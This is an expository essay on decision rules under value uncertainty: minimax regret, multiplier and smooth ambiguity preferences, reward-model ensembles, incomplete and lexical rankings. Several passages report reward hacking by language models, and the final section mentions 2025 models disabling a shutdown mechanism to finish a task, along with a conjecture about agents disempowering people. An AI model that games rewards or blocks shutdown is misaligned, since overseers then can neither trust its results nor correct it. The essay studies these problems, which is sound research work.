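Subtracting 10 from v2 lowers every option's value by the same amount, so no regret changes. Tripling v2 raises C's largest regret to 6, while B's stays at 5. Minimax regret therefore requires comparable units but not comparable levels, as averaging does. With two specifications and two options, it makes the same choice as averaging at equal credences, because both select the option with the larger advantage under the specification that favours it.

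Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, set out the economist Jörg Stoye's axioms for the rule. Within each menu the ranking must be complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, and it must rank constant acts the same way in every menu. Four further axioms give the rule its character:

- Menu-relative independence: mixing every option in the menu with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking unchanged.
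- Symmetry: exchanging the roles of two specifications makes no difference, so neither counts as more likely.
- Ambiguity aversion: another name for the uncertainty aversion axiom behind maxmin.
- Independence of never strictly optimal alternatives: adding an option that is not strictly best under any specification leaves the ranking of the others unchanged.

Menu-relative independence holds because mixing every option on the menu half and half with B halves every gap between options. The largest regrets of A and B both fall from 5 to 2.5, so the two remain tied, whereas maxmin breaks the tie.

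The agent still prefers mixing. If it can choose only A, B or a fair toss between them, its largest regret is 5 for either A or B and 2.5 for the toss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom rules out this preference, because the axiom applies to a single ranking that stays the same in every menu. The agent also violates the strict part of the Pareto condition, because (5, 0) and (4, 0) both have a largest regret of 5 when B is available.

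Symmetry makes credences irrelevant to the choice, but the model in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) combines regret with judgements of likelihood. One special case scores each option by its highest expected regret over a set of probability distributions. If the credence in v1 ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across the set, A and B each score 4, D scores 3 and C scores 2, so the agent again chooses C.

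### Dependence on the menu

Suppose the agent must choose between P, worth (4, 1), and Q, worth (2, 2), and cannot randomise. P's largest regret is 1 and Q's is 2, so it chooses P. We then add R, worth (−1, 6).

| Option | Value profile | Largest regret without R | Largest regret with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Q | (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| R | (−1, 6) | not available | 5 |

The agent now chooses Q, although it has not chosen R and neither P nor Q has changed. Averaging at equal credences ranks P above Q in both menus, and maxmin ranks Q above P in both.

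A defender can reply that R changes what the agent gives up by choosing P. If v2 turns out to be correct, the agent loses at most 1 unit without R and 5 with it. People who expect to feel bad about missed opportunities have a further reason to care which opportunities exist. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses this kind of menu dependence to identify when an agent perceives ambiguity.

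The reply is weak if v1 and v2 score only what happens, because P leads to the same outcome whether or not R was available. Bad feelings, like the value of a fair toss, count only if the specifications score them. Menu dependence also lets anyone who controls the menu steer the agent from P to Q by adding R.

With three specifications, the agent's pairwise choices can form a cycle. Offered (3, 2, 0) or (0, 3, 2), it chooses the former, because its largest regret would be 2 rather than 3. For the same reason it chooses (0, 3, 2) over (2, 0, 3), and (2, 0, 3) over (3, 2, 0). This can happen even though the agent's ranking within each menu is transitive. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) examines how far an agent's choices can depend on its opportunities while staying consistent over time.

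Menu dependence is easier to accept when the agent has no meaningful way to compare levels, because the best available option then provides a zero that the agent would otherwise have to invent. The agent could avoid menu dependence by measuring regret from a fixed benchmark, such as the best outcome conceivable under each specification, but its rule would then be maxmin with a particular zero, and it would lose menu-relative independence. Normalising has a similar drawback. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a method cannot be independent of irrelevant alternatives if it respects the Pareto condition and doesn't let one utility function dictate the choice.

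Gulko and Leung propose a related rule, maximin safety, which sets each specification's zero at its worst available option and maximises the smallest margin above zero across specifications. They illustrate it with hunters fleeing a bear along a road that may be wet or dry. Sprinting covers a distance of 1 on a wet road and 9 on a dry one, hustling covers 3 on a wet road and 6 on a dry one, and jogging covers 2 on either. If some hunters sprint and others jog, a hunter who hustles is never the slowest.

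Maximin safety has the same axioms as minimax regret, except that the agent must ignore added options that are never strictly worst. An option that is worse than another under every specification can therefore affect the choice. Under maximin safety, an agent choosing between only P and Q is indifferent, since each is the worst under one specification. If N, worth (3, 0), is added, the agent chooses P, which now beats the worst option by at least 1 under both specifications. Adding N does not change the choice under minimax regret.

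People sometimes choose this way. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of 106 people took a good pen instead of $6. When the experimenters also offered an unattractive pen to another 115 people, 46% took the good one. The rule makes sense for the hunters because the bear catches whoever is slowest. An agent unsure of its values is not in such a contest, and neither v1 nor v2 assigns any value to doing better than N.

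## Graded pessimism and learned reward models

An averaging agent ignores how much its value specifications differ on an option, and a maxmin agent considers only the lowest value that any of them assigns. Other rules let the agent set its degree of caution between these extremes. Economists worked out the axioms for the main intermediate rules in the 2000s, and developers who train language models on learned rewards now use some of the same formulas.

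### A penalty for pessimistic credences

Maxmin over a range of credences treats every credence inside the range as reasonable and every credence outside it as impossible. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace this sharp boundary with a penalty. Their agent scores an option at

min over p of (Σ p_i·v_i + c(p)),

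where p can be any assignment of credences and c(p) is larger for less plausible ones. One can imagine an opponent who picks the credences that make the option look worst, but who must pay the agent c(p) for the choice. Economists call preferences of this form variational. If the penalty is zero within a range of credences and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin. If it is zero for a single assignment of credences and infinite for all others, the rule is averaging.

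The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a particular penalty for decision makers who have a best guess q but do not fully trust it. The penalty is θ times the relative entropy Σ p_i·log(p_i/q_i), which measures how far p is from q. The resulting rule, called multiplier preferences, has a simple formula, which Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, uses throughout. The option's score is

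−θ·log Σ q_i·exp(−v_i/θ).

A higher θ means more trust in q. The score approaches the average as θ grows and the minimum as θ shrinks towards zero.

Suppose q gives v1 and v2 one half each and θ is 2. The opponent's best move against option A is to lower the credence in v1 to about 0.08. This cuts A's expected value to 0.38 and incurs a penalty of 0.85, so A's score is their sum, 1.23. At θ = 20, the penalty for the same move would be far too large, so the opponent lowers the credence only to 0.44, and A scores 2.34.

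| Option | Value profile | Lowest value | θ = 2 | θ = 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 0 | 1.23 | 2.34 | 2.5 |
| B | (0, 5) | 0 | 1.23 | 2.34 | 2.5 |
| C | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair toss between A and B | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The agent ranks A below D at θ = 2 and above D at θ = 20, and the order reverses at a θ of about 6.1. C ranks first in every column, but the agent keeps choosing it for longer at a lower θ as evidence for v1 builds up. The agent switches from C to A at a credence in v1 of 0.85 with θ = 2 and 0.63 with θ = 20, compared with 0.6 under averaging.

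The caution is less moderate when the stakes are large compared with θ. In the earlier case, the agent has a credence of 0.001 in a third specification, v3, under which D is worth 10,000 and the other options are worth nothing. At θ = 2, D scores 2.002 and C scores 2.99. D's score would be no higher if v3 assigned it a trillion, because exp(−v/θ) is already almost zero. But if v3 instead assigns −100 to C, C's multiplier score falls to −86, even though its average is still 2.9. An unlikely disaster counts at its full size minus θ·log(1/q), which is about 14 here.

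### What remains of independence

The toss between A and B scores 2.5 at every θ, and A and B each score less, so the agent violates independence however large θ is. Variational preferences satisfy a weaker axiom, weak certainty independence. Suppose the agent mixes two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion. Replacing that constant act with another, while keeping the proportion, must not change how the agent ranks the two mixtures.

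Certainty independence, the axiom behind maxmin, also requires the ranking to stay the same when the mixing proportion changes, and the multiplier rule violates this requirement. At θ = 2 the agent ranks D above A. But when each is mixed with a three-quarters chance of C, the mixture with A has the profile (3.5, 2.25) and scores 2.78, while the mixture with D scores 2.75. If D replaces C as the constant act, the scores are 2.03 and 2, so the mixture with A still ranks higher, as weak certainty independence requires. The ranking reverses because mixing leaves only a quarter of the original stakes, and the agent is less cautious about small stakes. Being less cautious when less is at stake seems reasonable, but maxmin does not allow it.

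Maccheroni and colleagues doubted that any meaningful axiom would single out the multiplier rule among variational preferences, because relative entropy is such a specific formula. Strzalecki proved that three of Savage's axioms single it out. The first, P4, says that a preference for betting on one event over another does not depend on the stakes. The second, the sure-thing principle, says that if two acts have the same consequence in some state, their ranking must not depend on what that consequence is. The multiplier rule satisfies this principle because each specification contributes its own term to the sum, and equal terms cancel. The third requires that the states can be divided into ever smaller events. An agent with two value specifications can use the multiplier rule, but the theorem does not show that the agent's axioms lead to it.

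The parameter θ is measured in the same units as value, so an agent that doubles all its values must double θ to keep its ranking. The rule also requires the agent to compare levels of value across specifications. Adding 10 to every value under v2 multiplies v2's term by exp(−10/θ), which at θ = 2 has the same effect on the ranking as dividing v2's weight by about 148. An arbitrary choice of v2's zero point can therefore affect the ranking as much as strong evidence against v2.

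Without the coin toss, this caution would look the same as ordinary risk aversion. An agent that applies the function −exp(−v/2) to the value of each outcome and then averages ranks A, B, C and D exactly as the multiplier agent with θ = 2 does. But it applies the function to the outcomes of the toss one by one, so it ranks the toss equal to A, while the multiplier agent ranks the toss above D. Strzalecki makes the same point about bets on money, where the two kinds of caution can be told apart only if the agent faces two sources of uncertainty and treats them differently.

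### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, express caution through a curve. Applied to value specifications, their rule scores a lottery at

Σ q_i·φ(E[v_i]),

where E[v_i] is the lottery's expected value under specification i and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line the agent averages, and if φ flattens as value rises the agent is cautious. The agent that took the square root of each expected value, in the discussion of averaging, was following this rule. With φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ) the ranking is the same as under multiplier preferences.

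The smooth rule rests on three assumptions. First, the agent maximises expected utility when it chooses between lotteries with known probabilities. Second, it maximises expected utility when it bets on which probability distribution is right, though it may be more averse to risk in these bets. Third, it treats an ordinary act as a bet that pays, for each distribution, the sure amount the act would be worth if that distribution were right. Independence therefore holds for each kind of uncertainty separately and fails only when an option combines them, as a coin toss between A and B does. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who gives a certain expert a 20% chance of being the best informed but considers this a much less informed guess than a 20% chance in a lottery.

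In its full form, the rule can also represent doubt about the credences themselves. Suppose the agent is sure that v1 should have a credence of one third but has no idea how to divide the rest between v2 and v3. The following options come from Klibanoff and colleagues' adaptation of an example by Daniel Ellsberg, with value specifications in place of events.

| Option | Value profile | Range of possible averages |
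|---|---|---|
| F | (10, 0, 0) | 3.33 |
| G | (0, 10, 0) | 0 to 6.67 |
| F′ | (10, 0, 10) | 3.33 to 10 |
| G′ | (0, 10, 10) | 6.67 |

Many people would choose F over G and G′ over F′, because F and G′ have definite averages. This combination violates the sure-thing principle, since F′ and G′ differ from F and G only in the value they share under v3. The multiplier rule therefore cannot produce it, but the smooth rule can. Let φ be the square root, and suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the remaining two thirds belongs entirely to v2 or entirely to v3. F then scores 1.83 and G 1.29, while F′ scores 2.49 and G′ 2.58. It is debatable whether this pattern is rational, as Klibanoff and colleagues admit.

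Their main argument for the rule is that it separates what the agent believes from how cautious it is. In maxmin, a wide range of credences may reflect poor evidence or a strong dislike of uncertainty, and the rule doesn't distinguish the two. Under the smooth rule, evidence changes q but not φ. An agent that learns about values can therefore become more confident in v1 without also having to decide how much less cautious to be.

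None of these rules protects the agent if the correct specification is missing from its list. Relative entropy is infinite if p gives any weight to a possibility that q excludes, so the imagined opponent can only reweight the specifications already there. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2024) study an agent that has several probabilistic models and fears that all of them are wrong. The agent considers every probability distribution, but penalizes each one more the further it is from the nearest model. They show that certainty independence would exclude this fear, which is another reason to adopt only the weak version.

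Maselli (2025), in *Misspecification Averse Preferences*, separates this fear from uncertainty about which model fits best. His example is a monopolist who chooses a price using a set of possible distributions of what buyers will pay. If the monopolist plans for the worst distribution in the set but never doubts the set itself, an arbitrarily small error in the set can reduce the guaranteed profit to zero. Any degree of concern about such errors prevents this collapse. The lesson applies to wrong credences but not to missing value specifications, because these theories assume that the agent can list every state.

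### Ensembles of reward models

Machine learning has its own versions of these rules. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, pair averaging, maxmin and variational preferences with common ways of fitting a statistical model, then build a new method on the smooth rule. The uncertainty in their paper is about the distribution of the data, whereas in training from human feedback the reward itself is uncertain.

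In 2024 Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of several reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. They found the two pessimistic methods reduced reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions that year but warned that the models in an ensemble can share errors. Taking the lowest score could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its models were too alike.

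Hahami and colleagues derive all three methods from the multiplier formula. They treat the reward r for a response as uncertain and let an opponent shift its distribution towards low values, at a cost of β times the relative entropy. The response's effective reward is then

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, this is the mean, and when β is close to zero, it is the lowest score in the ensemble. If the uncertainty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², this equals exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Developers usually subtract a penalty from the training objective for drifting from a reference model, and β is also the strength of that penalty. Hahami and colleagues use one number for both purposes for simplicity, though they note that the roles are distinct.

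Suppose two reward models score response A at 5 and 0, giving a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 6.25. At β = 20, the variance formula and the exact formula both give 2.34. At β = 2, the variance formula gives 0.94 instead of 1.23, and at β = 1 it gives −0.63, which is lower than either model's score. A response that both models score at 0 would then rank above A, although one model scores A higher and the other scores the two equally. Unlike the exact formula, the variance penalty can therefore violate the Pareto condition in a choice between two single responses.

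The derivation alone does not justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian calculation, which treats the language model's behaviour as an inference about which responses are best, gives β·log E[exp(r/β)] instead. This formula rewards uncertainty. At β = 2, it gives A a value of 3.77 and ranks A above C. Choosing the pessimistic formula depends on the prior belief that a high but disputed score is more likely to be an error than a discovery.

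The estimates are also rough in practice. With five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true value. The exact formula avoids estimating the variance, but at low β a single low score can dominate the result.

### Scoring responses and scoring policies

Whatever the formula, scoring each response separately produces one number per response. Call this number r̃(y). A policy that gives response y with probability π(y) then has the score

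Σ π(y)·r̃(y),

which is the expected value of a single, fixed reward function. Leaving aside the drift penalty, a developer who maximises it satisfies independence, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees. All the pessimism has gone into the numbers.

Like other caution applied outcome by outcome, graded pessimism violates the Pareto condition. If the possible responses are A, B and D and θ is 2, a policy that tosses a coin between A and B scores only 1.23, so the developer trains the model to produce D, although both reward models prefer the toss. A higher θ makes such cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them. At θ = 20 the toss scores 2.34, which is still lower than a response that both reward models score at 2.4.

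The developer could instead calculate the policy's expected reward under each model, then apply the pessimistic formula to those totals. This ranks the toss above D, but also above A and B, so it breaks independence instead. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes reward-robust training in this form, where the learner seeks the policy with the highest total reward under the worst reward function in a set. A strict minimum over totals satisfies only the weak part of the Pareto condition, while the multiplier formula satisfies all of it.

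Because a language model answers many prompts, an intermediate option is to apply pessimism to each prompt separately. Suppose one prompt allows the responses A and D, and another allows B and D. Maxmin within each prompt selects D both times, for a total of 4 under each reward model. Answering A to the first and B to the second would total 5 under each. This hedges between the reward models without a coin flip, because A and B are given to different prompts. To respect the Pareto condition, the developer has to apply pessimism to the total over all prompts.

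The drift penalty creates a preference for mixing even when the reward is certain. If the reference model gives A and B with equal probability, a policy that always gives A incurs a penalty of β·log 2, or 1.39 at β = 2, while a fair toss incurs none. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) interprets the penalty as protection against an opponent who changes the rewards. In this example, the policy that always gives A is protected against a drop of up to 1.39 in A's reward. The amount of protection depends on how far the policy departs from the reference model, not on whether the reward models disagree. A developer who uses both the penalty and an ensemble is therefore hedging against two different errors.

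### Experiments with robust training

Wang and colleagues tested whether it is better to guard against low reward or against high regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the same reward function. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on one reward model's scores and evaluated it with a larger reward model held out from training. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons between responses. The training objective contained no drift penalty.

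This experiment models uncertainty with an opponent rather than a list of specifications with credences. For each prompt, the opponent may change the learned rewards by up to δ in total, divided among the possible responses in any way. If the aim is to maximise the worst-case reward, the opponent subtracts all of δ from the reward for the response the policy gives most often, so the policy's score is its expected learned reward minus δ times the probability of that response. If the aim is to minimise regret, the opponent instead adds δ to the reward for a response that the policy gives too rarely.

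Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 3 and 2, and δ is 2. Maximising worst-case reward means giving each response half the time. Minimising the largest possible regret means giving the first response three quarters of the time. That regret is then 0.75, whether the opponent raises the first reward to 5 or the second to 4. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule does at least as well as the worst-case rule whenever the learned reward model ranks the responses correctly. If the ranking in this example were wrong, the even split would do better. The theorem is therefore of little use for the worst cases of reward hacking, when bad responses get the highest scores.

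The table gives each method's best result on the held-out reward model at any point in training, measured as improvement over the initial model. It also gives the improvement in the training reward at that point. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms that simply maximise the learned reward.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
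| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The results are good evidence that worst-case reward was too cautious in this setting, since both regret methods beat it by a wide margin. They are weaker evidence for regret over ordinary training. The simpler version, which gives its bonus to a single sampled response, did slightly worse than PPO. The full version needed two additions to beat PPO: it spreads the bonus over several responses and increases δ as the model drifts from its starting point. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to set the initial δ and tune the method. The judge was itself a learned model, so a high score does not establish that people would prefer the responses.

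The results also do not favour one set of axioms. The regret and worst-case rules, which both give the policy a reason to randomise, came first and last. PPO, GRPO and the two ensemble methods, which score responses one at a time, consistent with independence, came in between. Performance probably depended more on how well the assumed errors matched the real ones than on whether the rule satisfied independence. An agent unsure between v1 and v2 also faces a different problem, because neither specification is a noisy estimate of the other.

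Other work from 2026 mostly refines the scoring of individual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism after training, when a language model generates several responses and a reward model picks the best. It subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score. This works if the estimate is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones, so that a good response keeps most of its score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to adjust how much each response influences training. In tests on three datasets, this method led to less reward hacking than ordinary GRPO.

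*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward both where an ensemble disagrees and where the human annotators do. Disagreement within an ensemble may disappear with more data, but annotators may disagree because they value different things, and giving every disputed response a low score then favours compromises like C. Here too, the result depends on where zero is set. A discount that halves an uncertain reward of 4 also halves an uncertain penalty of −4, which makes a possibly harmful response look better.

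Caution at one stage of training can even make a later stage worse. Developers often train a model first on a fixed set of data, keeping it close to a reference model, and then let it learn from new responses that a reward model scores. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which uses an ensemble of three reward models, found that a more conservative first stage, usually assumed to make the second safer, can instead amplify reward hacking once the model produces responses unlike those the reward models learned from.

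## Leaving options unranked and giving one value absolute priority

The cautious rules described so far rank every pair of options on a menu, but their caution leads them to violate independence or the Pareto condition. An agent can satisfy both if it gives up completeness or continuity. Giving up completeness lets it leave some pairs of options unranked, and giving up continuity lets it put one value specification absolutely ahead of another.

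### Ranking by agreement

The simplest incomplete rule ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every value specification does. In the running example, both specifications rank C above the toss between A and B, and the toss above D. A and B are unranked against each other and against everything else, because v1 puts A first and B last, while v2 does the reverse.

Being unranked is different from being equally good. If two options are equally good, any improvement to one breaks the tie, but raising A from (5, 0) to (5.1, 0.1) leaves it unranked against C. Also, C is unranked against A and A is unranked against D, yet C is better than D.

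The rule satisfies the Pareto condition by construction, and it also satisfies independence. Suppose the agent mixes X and Y separately with the same third option, giving X and Y the same positive probability α in their respective mixtures. Under each specification, the difference in expected value between the mixtures is α times the difference between X and Y, so it has the same sign. The toss is unranked against both A and B, so the agent doesn't strictly prefer it to either.

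Robert Aumann began the search for a general theorem about such rankings in 1962. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that for any ranking that satisfies the other standard axioms, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery ranks at least as high as another if and only if its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set. The theorem assumes that the outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite list does.

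The theorem needs a different version of continuity. The usual version requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one, but no mixture of (3, 3) and (0, 0) is exactly as good as (2, 1). The replacement requires that if each lottery in one converging sequence ranks at least as high as its counterpart in another, the first sequence's limit ranks at least as high as the second's.

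This agent doesn't need a common scale. Doubling every v2 number, adding 10 to each, or adding the average of v1 and v2 to the list of specifications changes none of its rankings. But the agent doesn't use its credences, so even if it is 99% confident in v1, it leaves A and C unranked. The agent could instead require agreement across a range of credences, but that does need a common scale. With a credence in v1 between 0.7 and 0.9, A averages at least 3.5 and so beats C.

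### Choosing between unranked options

An incomplete ranking often leaves several options that nothing beats. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules for narrowing the choice. The first keeps every option unless another beats it under every specification, which leaves A, B and C. The second keeps only options that are best under at least one specification, which leaves A and B but excludes the compromise, C. The second rule also keeps C if the agent counts averages of v1 and v2 as specifications, because C is best when the credence in v1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent may still choose A under both rules, so neither requires it to hedge.

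*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) recommends uncertain objectives for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. It starts from theorems in population ethics in which plausible principles together require a cycle, such as X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. A system can avoid the cycle by leaving comparisons open, but it must leave at least two open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity. If the system instead spreads its credence over complete rankings, each ranking violates at least one principle. With three principles in the cycle, the system must therefore give at least one of them a probability of 1/3 or more of being violated.

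Eckersley also conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain of will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. An agent that averages over its specifications is also uncertain, but until it learns something about values, it behaves exactly like an agent certain of the mean utility function. Any protection against disempowerment would therefore have to come from how the agent acts on its uncertainty.

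For unranked options, Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a person, searching for a clearly better action, choosing at random or treating the options as equally good. Some of these work badly in the example. An agent that treats C as equal to A, and A as equal to D, must by transitivity treat C as equal to D, although both specifications rank C higher. An agent that chooses among A, B and C with equal probability gets an expected value of about 2.67 under each specification, which is worse than choosing C. Doing nothing also has its own value profile, which may be bad.

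### Completing the ranking cautiously

Another response is to fill the gaps by a rule. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, pair an incomplete ranking with a complete one. The incomplete ranking covers choices that the agent can convince others are right, and the complete ranking covers choices that nobody can convince the agent are wrong. Two axioms connect them:

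- Consistency: if the incomplete ranking puts one act at least as high as another, so does the complete ranking.
- Caution: if the incomplete ranking does not put an act at least as high as some constant act, the complete ranking puts the constant act at least as high.

*Objective rationality* (2016) explains how these axioms lead to maxmin. Together, the axioms imply uncertainty aversion, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem applies to the complete ranking. Consistency ensures that both rankings can use the same utility function, and caution ensures that they use the same set of credences.

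If every credence in v1 from 0 to 1 is possible, caution lowers A's score to 0, for the same reason it fell to 1 when the credences ran from 0.2 to 0.8. The toss still scores 2.5, so the agent again violates independence.

Caution causes the violation, not completeness. Averaging with positive weights also ranks every pair of options and preserves every ranking on which the specifications agree. It satisfies consistency and independence, but it violates caution by putting A, which averages 2.5, above D. Maxmin loses some of the original ranking because it treats (5, 0) and (4, 0) as equal. Consistency allows this because it only requires that an option ranked at least as high as another stay at least as high, not that a strictly higher option stay strictly higher.

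Cerreia-Vioglio gives the same account of an agent that is unsure of its utility function. For the person torn between two views of money, the sure $30 and the even chance of $100 are unranked at first because the two views rank them differently. Comparing each option's lowest certainty equivalent completes the ranking in favour of the $30.

### Moral theories that are only roughly comparable

Riedener extends the case for averaging to moral theories that lack a precise common scale by allowing the agent's ranking of prospects with stated probabilities to be incomplete. In the extended theorem, the ranking must be transitive and satisfy independence and the sequence version of continuity, and some combination of a theory and an outcome must be best and another worst. Under a clause added to the Pareto condition, if all theories but one rank two options equally, the agent may rank one at least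 as high as the other only if the remaining theory does. This prevents the agent from filling gaps where a theory leaves options unranked.

Under these premises, there is a set of ways to assign values to the theories' outcomes. The agent ranks one option at least as high as another if and only if the first option's expected value is at least as high under every assignment in the set. The following averages show how this works when the worth of a v2 unit is uncertain, using v1's units and equal credences.

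| Option | v2 unit worth 0.5 | v2 unit worth 0.7 | v2 unit worth 1.4 | v2 unit worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 5 |
| C | 2.25 | 2.55 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3 |

If the unit is worth between 0.7 and 1.4, C is best, D is worst, and only A and B are unranked. If it is worth between 0.5 and 2, the only ranking left is C above D. So this approach leaves far fewer pairs of options unranked than requiring the theories themselves to agree, provided the range isn't too wide.

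The theorem takes the probabilities as given. To derive an agent's credences from its judgements, Riedener adds an axiom requiring its ordinary ranking to match its ranking for some stated probabilities. Riedener admits that this axiom is unduly strong, since it nearly assumes the credences it is meant to reveal. It also excludes vague credences, so any incompleteness in the ranking must come from values.

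### Trading C for D

The standard argument for completeness is a money pump. Suppose the agent holds C and a trader offers A in exchange. Neither is better, so the agent may accept. The trader then offers D for A, and the agent may accept again. It ends up with D, which both specifications rank below C. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a sequence of this kind in 1997.

The agent's preferences permit these trades but do not require them. In the money pump against cyclic preferences, the agent strictly prefers each new drink to the one it holds. Here it can refuse D without acting against any preference. If it follows a policy of never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down, it will keep A after giving up C.

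An agent that knows in advance which trades are coming can always follow this policy. It looks ahead and continues along a path only if the path leads to at least one outcome that ranks below none of the options it is giving up. It can then choose that outcome. The policy also allows any available outcome the agent strictly prefers to that one, because strict preference is transitive, so the preferred outcome also ranks below none of the options given up.

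The policy requires the agent to keep track of totals. Suppose it chooses between A and C today and between B and C tomorrow, and the values of the two choices are added together. Choosing A and then B gives (5, 5), which is worse than the (6, 6) from choosing C twice, even though each choice looks acceptable by itself. To avoid this, an agent that chose A today must remember that it gave up the chance of (6, 6) and choose C tomorrow, for a total of (8, 3).

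The agent's response to an offer of D for A now depends on whether it once held C. A critic may object to this, but the agent's preferences permit either response, so its history affects only choices that its values leave open. An agent that forgets its past or meets unexpected offers can still end up worse off, but the cause is then a gap in its memory or information.

The "coherence theorems" that some writers on AI safety cite do not rule out incomplete preferences in capable agents. These writers claim that they do, because an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must sometimes choose a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's describe which preferences fit a utility function, and neither is about exploitation. Dutch book theorems are about credences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.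 Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend all four expected utility axioms, but his arguments for the three besides completeness also assume completeness.

### Absolute priority

The continuity axiom rules out lexical priority, under which no gain on a lower value, however large or likely, makes up for any loss on a higher one. If v1 has priority over v2, the agent compares options by their expected value under v1 and consults v2 only to break ties. It therefore ranks A above an option worth 4.99 under v1 and 1,000,000 under v2.

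This rule satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and the Pareto condition. It violates only continuity, as does using a less probable moral theory as a tie-breaker. But it is a poor way to hedge between rival specifications, since the agent chooses A over C even if it is almost certain that v2 is correct. Lexical priority is better suited to a constraint that the agent must respect than to a guess about what is valuable.

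Some moral theories instead violate continuity through thresholds. In one of Riedener's examples, exposing someone to more than a 1% risk of death for the sake of a minor pleasure violates that person's rights, and avoiding such violations takes priority over everything else. A 1% risk of killing Brown is then better than a 1% risk of killing both White and Blue, which is better than killing Brown for certain. Any mixture of the best and worst options raises the risk to Brown above 1%, so it ranks below the middle option however small the chance of the worst.

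Dropping the completeness axiom still doesn't allow lexical rankings. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a ranking defined by agreement among real-valued utility functions always satisfies a continuity axiom. Lexical rankings violate that axiom, so no list of such functions can reproduce one. Riedener's theorem for incomplete rankings excludes lexical comparisons for the same reason.

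### AI assistants and shutdown

Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe AI systems need both incomplete and lexical preferences. They start from three principles: an assistant's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from the person's behaviour.

Their case for incompleteness concerns people who must choose between options they cannot rank. They suppose such a person averages two utility functions with a weight that varies from one choice to the next. If the weight on v1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the person chooses A over C whenever the weight exceeds 0.6, or about 16% of the time, but never chooses D over C. An assistant that treats the varying choices as mistakes will conclude the person is unreliable. If it is also certain what the person's utility function is, it will expect to do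 better by acting without asking. Letting people answer that they cannot rank two options removes this false evidence of error.

This is a good reason to collect different data, but a weaker reason to give the assistant incomplete preferences. An assistant could model how the person's weight varies, as the paper's formula does, and still rank every option itself.

Benavoli and colleagues also claim that no other action beats deferring to a rational person who can leave options unranked, but this doesn't hold in general. Suppose the status quo is worth (2, 2) under the two value functions, and the assistant's proposal is equally likely to be worth (5, 1) or (1, 5). The person knows which it is. In their model, the person keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better under both functions, so deferring yields (2, 2). Acting immediately has an expected value of (3, 3), which is better under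 both. In their proof, they assume that deferring secures the higher value under each function separately, but a person who faces a trade-off cannot secure both.

Benavoli and colleagues' argument for lexical preferences concerns shutdown. They cite experiments in which several 2025 language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They want an agent that never blocks shutdown when a person orders it, never causes shutdown otherwise, and has preferences about its task that are independent of its preferences about shutdown. Independence makes the agent's utility the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. They prove that the agent can then meet the other requirements only if the shutdown term depends on the person's instruction, for instance by giving a bonus for obeying it.

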